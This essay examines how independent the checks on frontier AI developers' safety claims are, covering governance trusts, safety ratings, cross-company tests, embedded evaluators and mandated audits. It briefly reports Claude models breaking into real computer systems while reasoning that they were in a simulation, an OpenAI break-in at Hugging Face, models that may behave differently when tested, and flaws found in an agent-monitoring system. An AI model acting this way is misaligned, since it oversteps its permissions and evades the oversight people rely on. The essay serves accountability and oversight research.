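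A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose giving safety cases to challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. They want some challengers from inside the company and some from outside, because they think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

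Small biases matter in a safety case because they compound. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, many fewer than a whole safety case, and all of them had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If a safety team wrote 99.3% for each part where an unbiased reader would have written 97%, the right figure for the conclusion would be 0.97^7, or about 81%, even though the team had exaggerated each number by only 2.3 percentage points.

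Barrett and colleagues also suggest having language models simulate the experts who supply the probabilities, since outsiders could rerun the exercise. A language model doesn't own shares, but if Google DeepMind used Gemini for this, the estimates would come from a model the company had trained itself.

An assigned critic may be less useful than a sincere one. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. A company that has mostly hired people who believe it is the lesser evil, and lost many who doubted it, may struggle to find a sincere critic.

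No company is known to employ anyone to attack the argument that it should be at the frontier at all. The closest example is from Anthropic, which in 2025 published a pilot report arguing that there was very little risk of its models sabotaging people's work, together with a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Publishing the review makes it harder to ignore, but the team examined arguments about models, not the argument for Anthropic being at the frontier.

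### Taking away the stake

Paying safety staff only in cash would remove one reason for bias before they look at any evidence, but others would remain. The E-Settle agents on a flat fee still favored their own side, and the Israeli voters kept their new opinions after they no longer held the assets. No frontier developer has announced that it pays its safety staff only in cash.

A company that wanted to try this with a few people should start with whoever decides whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic has tended to do the opposite. In 2024 it made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, with a large say in those decisions. Kaplan is one of the seven founders, so few people would lose more money from a pause.

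Anthropic and OpenAI let their managers keep equity but have given some power over those managers to people who are supposed to be independent. The table compares the two arrangements, based on Anthropic's 2026 filing, its announcements about trustees, and the terms OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it reorganized its business.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
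|---|---|---|
| Main power | Elects and removes a majority of the company's directors | Can require safeguards or halt a model's release |
| Financial stake | Trustees hold no equity | The Foundation owned about 26% of the company |
| Who picks the members | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's board |
| Known cases of overruling management | None | None |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

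The trust has five seats. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four were filled in late October: by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees can't decide whether to release a model. They can give advice and choose directors, who can fire the chief executive. Under the current safety policy, the trustees can also ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

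Anthropic says its trustees provide "impartial oversight." They have no financial stake in the company, so they lack the most obvious reason for bias, and ordinary shareholders who want faster growth can't vote them out. If Anthropic paused development and its share price halved, the founders would each lose about $10 billion, while Bernanke, a trustee, would lose no money.

The trust's majority on the board has been less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as of October 7. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and it hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei has the deciding vote in a tie. For about five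 months, he could therefore have won a vote against every director the trust had appointed, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. There is no sign that he won such a vote, and the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

A deeper problem is whether anyone can overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post, warned that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it. In October 2026 the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished, and loops called for Anthropic to release it. The share structure that Anthropic disclosed later that month gives a partial answer. The founders have a controlling share, and employees get a class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters but gives them no money. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that founders and employees can together overrule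 the trust.

That gives the final say to the people whose judgment the trust is meant to check. Unlike the trustees, the founders and many employees own shares, and they all chose to work at Anthropic. This arrangement may protect the company from foolish or captured trustees, a real danger when five people can pick a board. But if the trustees ever conclude that Anthropic has itself become reckless, they will have to persuade the people least likely to believe it.

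Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share never expires, but the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees made their career in AI safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

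OpenAI's committee has a more direct power, since it can stop a release without replacing any directors. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. As written, that rule is stronger than Anthropic's, which tells directors to balance the two.

The committee's independence is weaker. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganization. The Foundation plans to spend that money on curing diseases, among other things, so its directors are in the same position as an employee who has pledged her shares to charity, even though none of the money is their own. All of them except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's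 board. Kolter could attend that board's meetings only as an observer.

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. It may have done so many times, which would be the best evidence that the safeguard works, but OpenAI's staff and critics can only guess.

OpenAI's earlier board overruled management once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Its independent directors held no equity, but employees did, and the firing put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

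Loyalty, anger at a badly explained decision and fear for their jobs could have moved the employees as much as money did. The firing may not have been about safety, since OpenAI later said an outside law firm had found other causes. But the episode shows that directors without a financial stake can't easily govern people who have one. Anthropic's employees would be able to vote, instead of having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

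The other developers have fewer safeguards to examine. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so no committee there can overrule him for long. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, the legal form that lets Anthropic's directors weigh the company's mission against profit.

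### Who chooses the overseers, and what they hear

Anthropic's founders designed the trust, and the trustees consult the company when they choose new colleagues. This matters even if management doesn't pack the trust with friends. Someone who thinks building frontier AI is indefensible is unlikely to be invited, and might well refuse. The trustees therefore probably start out thinking that Anthropic should exist, much as its employees do.

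Anthropic's trustees can also go on to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company beforehand. But a trustee who might want such a job someday has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no shares. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would remove most of that incentive.

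The trustees' dependence on the company for information is harder to fix. Anthropic has to tell the trust before it takes certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On most other matters, the trustees, who all have other posts, depend on what Anthropic's staff choose to show them. If staff have convinced themselves that a test result is nothing to worry about, they will pass on a reassuring summary without hiding anything. Embedded evaluators could give the trustees a second account of the same test.

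OpenAI's directors once had even less information. Helen Toner, one of those who voted to fire Altman, said in 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT and that the directors learned of it on Twitter.

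## Outside tests of which developer is more careful

Outside assessors could check what management tells directors and trustees, but they also have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. The best experiment on fixing this conflict took place in Indian factories.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

From 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory picked its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement, using 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

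1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), and most readings fell just below it. When the engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Some auditors probably hadn't measured anything, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly.

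Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors. Under the old system, the regulator already certified auditors, could decertify those who cheated, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Those safeguards weren't enough while the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

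Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The Gujarat auditors were mostly lying, while an AI evaluator's bias would more likely be sincere. Paying evaluators from a common fund might do less to reduce sincere bias than to reduce lying, as the E-Settle experiments suggest. Repeating the measurements would expose a sincere error as easily as a lie, but a factory's chimney emissions can be measured and compared with a legal limit, and nobody has a similar way to measure how careful an AI company is.

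Gujarat's plants also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of them had their water or electricity cut off on the regulator's orders.

### Ratings from public evidence

The best-known comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about. These are the grades for the five developers discussed here.

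| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

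Anthropic leads in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead, so Anthropic would stay first under almost any weighting of the six areas. This is decent evidence that Anthropic is the most careful of the five developers, and it doesn't depend on what Anthropic's staff think of themselves. But its lead over OpenAI is small, and the two have the same grade for existential safety, the area closest to the catastrophe that the lesser-evil claim is about.

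The index relies mainly on public information, and FLI says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. A careful company could therefore get a worse grade than a careless one because it publishes less. xAI didn't return FLI's questionnaire this time, so its practices may deserve better than an F, though a company with excellent safety practices would have an obvious reason to describe them.

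Some indicators measure how far a company agrees with FLI as well as how careful it is. Companies get credit for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organized by FLI, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that thinks such a ban would be dangerous can't honestly endorse the statement, so it can't get that credit.

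The experts FLI chose have no conflicts of interest, but they do have opinions. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Amodei answered in October, works there. An expert with that background has little reason to flatter Anthropic, which makes its first place more convincing. FLI also gave Musk's company a failing grade despite taking $10 million from him in 2015. But FLI keeps the individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed or whether one of them was unusually harsh.

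Other ratings have ordered the companies differently. In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored Meta's risk management at 22% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while FLI gave DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. SaferAI rated only risk management, while FLI's grades covered much more. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because FLI now uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the section on safety frameworks.

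Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* uses a more mechanical method, scoring a developer's disclosures one at a time. For example, Anthropic gets a point for describing how it acquires training data. Two people are more likely to agree on whether it did so than on a grade for "existential safety," but a company can disclose its methods in full and still be reckless. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, came first in the December 2025 edition of Stanford's index with 95 points out of 100.

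A ranking also can't show that the top-ranked developer is careful enough. FLI's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

### Testing each other's models

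In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

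Anthropic's praise for o3 is the most informative of these results, because the company had a strong incentive to find fault. If its staff had only wanted to show that OpenAI was reckless, they could have focused on GPT-4o.

The exercise didn't produce a ranking, and the companies didn't intend it to. Each used its own tests and knew its own models far better. Developers also tend to test for the dangers that worry them most and to train their models to avoid those dangers, so each company's models should do relatively well on its own tests. A company can also produce a well-behaved model while being careless about other things, such as protecting the model from theft.

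Rivals depend on each other's goodwill to test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

A neutral organization could run the same tests on every developer. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their internal tests to outside organizations, which would keep the questions private and share the results. Until such organizations exist, companies could agree on how to run public tests and sign a joint report. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published standardized crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily. Crash tests are easier to standardize, though, because a car can't recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, as an AI model might.

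Google has tried part of the necessary technology. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing organization AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Both sides approved the code that would run in a sealed part of Google's computers, and the questions and weights then entered it in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its model to pass the test. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and published no score, so outsiders cannot use this test to compare Gemini with Claude.

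METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closer to a common procedure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same pilot exercise, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside each company. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The exercise wasn't meant to rank the companies by how careful they were, and xAI didn't take part.

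### Evaluators at desks inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

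Preparing to share transcripts with outsiders has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of their work and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found some that the search had missed, including a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its milder July explanation, which was that the incidents were closer to operational failures because Claude had written that it thought it was in a simulation. It now says Claude's reasoning was biased toward concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

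Anthropic could have found all this by itself, and some of the correction came from its own further analysis. But the July explanation was more comfortable for the company, and its staff had more reason to question it once they knew METR would read the same transcripts.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR's staff. They had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

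METR's access let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet twofold. An unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This looks like a small example of motivated reasoning, in which a company picks the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions. A fair defense is that Anthropic also privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

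Readers can't judge METR's own conclusion nearly as well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to identify which findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could accelerate other developers. In November a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to hand over the full report and writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

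Anthropic's reason could well be right, since publishing methods that would help OpenAI go faster might make everyone less safe. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost any document about how it builds its models, and it decides when the reason applies. A committee of legislators could have read the report in confidence, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

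OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on any one assessor's judgment, but a limited scope could keep each of them away from the decisions that matter most.

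The table sets these checks beside the Gujarat reform.

| Check | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the company can withhold | One measure for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Chance | A common fund | None of the readings | Yes |
| FLI index | FLI | FLI | Anything it hasn't published | Yes, but experts set the weights |
| 2025 cross-tests | The two companies | The two companies | Each tester decided what to publish | No |
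| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee for the November report, but free use of Anthropic's models | Non-public information | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | No settled system | Confidential information; it can also request delays | No |

The embedded evaluators see the most, but the companies choose them. FLI chooses its own experts, but they see mostly what the companies publish.

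METR could offset some of this, because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It published an investigation of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in August 2026, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for an investigation of Claude's four incidents. If METR asked the same questions in both investigations, readers could compare how quickly each company noticed, how accurate its first explanation was, and what it changed afterwards. METR hasn't yet published a comparison.

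### What the evaluators stand to gain

An evaluator needs access to do its job, and for now the company it evaluates can withdraw that access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and isn't independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

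Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors may also befriend bank staff, but the bank can't remove them.

METR's published work is evidence against the suspicion that it is too friendly to Anthropic. METR corrected Anthropic's description of its own speed, and it reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator reluctant to criticize Anthropic might have found fewer, or said less about them. But these findings concern particular systems and numbers, and an evaluator whose friends work at Anthropic might report every flaw honestly without ever seriously asking whether the company should exist.

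Paying evaluators creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In September it also partnered on evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money helping businesses use AI, including Claude. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and there is no settled system yet for funding such work. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a finding that Claude is unsafe for businesses would hurt the part of its business that installs Claude.

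Bansal and Maini (2024) warned in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* about evaluators that also sell to developers, such as Scale AI, which supplied training data and ranked models. They argued that such evaluations can be biased even when everyone acts in good faith. Maini had an interest too, because he also worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. The next year Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, which gave anyone who had relied on Scale's rankings to compare Meta with its rivals reason to question them.

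Evaluators also benefit when people believe more evaluation is needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The argument is good, but the page also advertises Apollo's monitoring product, and seven weeks later OpenAI made Apollo an embedded assessor. An evaluator might struggle to stay in business if it found AI development perfectly safe, so this interest can bias evaluators against the companies as well as for them.

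Future jobs may be harder to police than fees. A METR researcher may sit for months beside people who earn much more than she does for similar work. A rule against holding equity doesn't stop her from hoping for a job that comes with it. She could agree to wait, say, two years before working for any company she has evaluated, as long as her employer paid her enough to make that bearable.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes a different protection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. This would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements, although readers would recheck the reasoning and not the underlying data. Six weeks after her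 essay, METR's report on Anthropic came out with redactions that removed much of this protection.

### Audits that the law requires

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers can't avoid these audits by withdrawing an invitation, as a company could with embedded evaluators.

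But making audits compulsory isn't enough. Gujarat's audits were compulsory and annual too, and certified outsiders carried them out. If Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. A similar rule for audits would do less harm if a state official could read the unredacted report.

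The auditors would also need a common standard. If they checked whether OpenAI followed OpenAI's safety framework and Anthropic followed Anthropic's, both companies could pass, and the one with the laxer framework would pass more easily. Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing, because companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify.

A state could copy Gujarat more closely by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, charging developers a fee in proportion to their revenue, drawing lots to decide who audits whom, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Nobody has tried this with AI developers. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them know people at the companies, so drawing lots would help less than it did in Gujarat, with its dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories.

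### Which part of the claim each test can reach

Most of these checks concern only the second of the three parts of the lesser-evil claim.

| Part of the claim | Possible test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | Score forecasts of what rivals do | Proposal, not yet run |
| We are more careful | Ratings from public evidence | Running |
| | Companies test each other's models | Run by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 |
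| | Embedded evaluators | Running at Anthropic and OpenAI, without a common measure |
| | Annual audits | Required in Illinois from 2028 |
| | Staff rate practices without company names | Proposal, not yet run |
| | Score forecasts of rivals' care | Proposal, not yet run |
| Our taking part reduces the risk | None; people have to argue about what would have happened otherwise | – |

FLI could run the test without names fairly cheaply, since it has already collected evidence on nine companies under the same headings. It could rewrite the entries in a uniform style and ask staff at all five developers to grade them, removing the names for half the staff. Suppose Google DeepMind's staff give their own company's practices 7.0 out of 10 without names and 8.2 with them, while people who work for none of the five give 6.9 without names and 7.2 with them. Seeing the name then raises the grade by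 1.2 points among DeepMind's staff and 0.3 among outsiders, and the difference of 0.9 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of loyalty.

If staff rate their employer higher when they see its name, some of the difference might reflect knowledge, because a DeepMind engineer who recognizes her employer knows how well it carries out a practice that sounds ordinary on paper. Some staff would also guess the company without the name, so the researchers should ask for a guess and look separately at the people who guessed wrong. They could use the same test to measure how many points campaigners deduct when they see the name Anthropic.

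Forecasts could test what staff believe about their rivals. Researchers would ask Anthropic's employees for the probability that OpenAI will do certain things in the next year, such as release a major model before its embedded assessors have reported on it. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and people can expect their best score by giving the probability they actually believe.

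One such question has already been settled. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and two months later OpenAI announced its four. An Anthropic employee who had given that a 20% chance would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a more trusting colleague who had given it 80% would have scored 0.04. (The question would have needed careful wording, because someone could argue that a limited scope and possible delays don't amount to matching.)

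One question proves very little, so researchers would need many. Suppose Anthropic's staff estimate the probability of each of 50 careless acts by OpenAI. Their estimates average 40%, but only 20% of the acts happen. If the events are independent, chance would usually move the result by about six percentage points, so an error of 20 points would be strong evidence that the staff think too badly of OpenAI. With ten questions, chance would move it by about 13 points, and the same error would be much weaker evidence.

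OpenAI's staff and some outsiders should answer the same questions as the rival developer's staff. If all three groups overestimate carelessness, the cause is probably general pessimism rather than loyalty. Paying respondents for accuracy wouldn't remove the bias the test is meant to detect, because the E-Settle agents stayed biased even when they had money at stake.

Forecasts can also test part of the claim that someone will build the technology anyway. Staff could predict whether a rival will keep a promise to slow down, or whether Congress will pass a limit on training. But nobody can score a forecast about what OpenAI would do when close to building superintelligence until it reaches that point, and people who predict ordinary behavior well may be poor at predicting behavior in that situation.

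No evaluator can observe how a developer's decision to build frontier AI affects its competitors. METR can estimate how much faster Anthropic is moving, but not how much faster OpenAI is moving because Anthropic is competing with it.

The history of safety policies shows how hard the question is. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework the following May. This sequence fits Amodei's "Race to the Top," but the companies might have written similar policies without Anthropic. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and a second summit was coming up when DeepMind published.

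Embedded evaluators are a better example for Amodei, since Altman said publicly that OpenAI would match what Anthropic had done. But Anthropic's announcement mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI might have brought some in anyway to keep that pledge, perhaps later or with less access.

Internal records could help show whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more or less careful. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" for ChatGPT in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which is good evidence that one company's launch can hurry another. A memo showing that OpenAI cut its testing short because of a new Claude model would be similar evidence against Anthropic. A memo showing that OpenAI's managers had rejected embedded evaluators until Anthropic announced its own would be the best evidence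 yet that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful.
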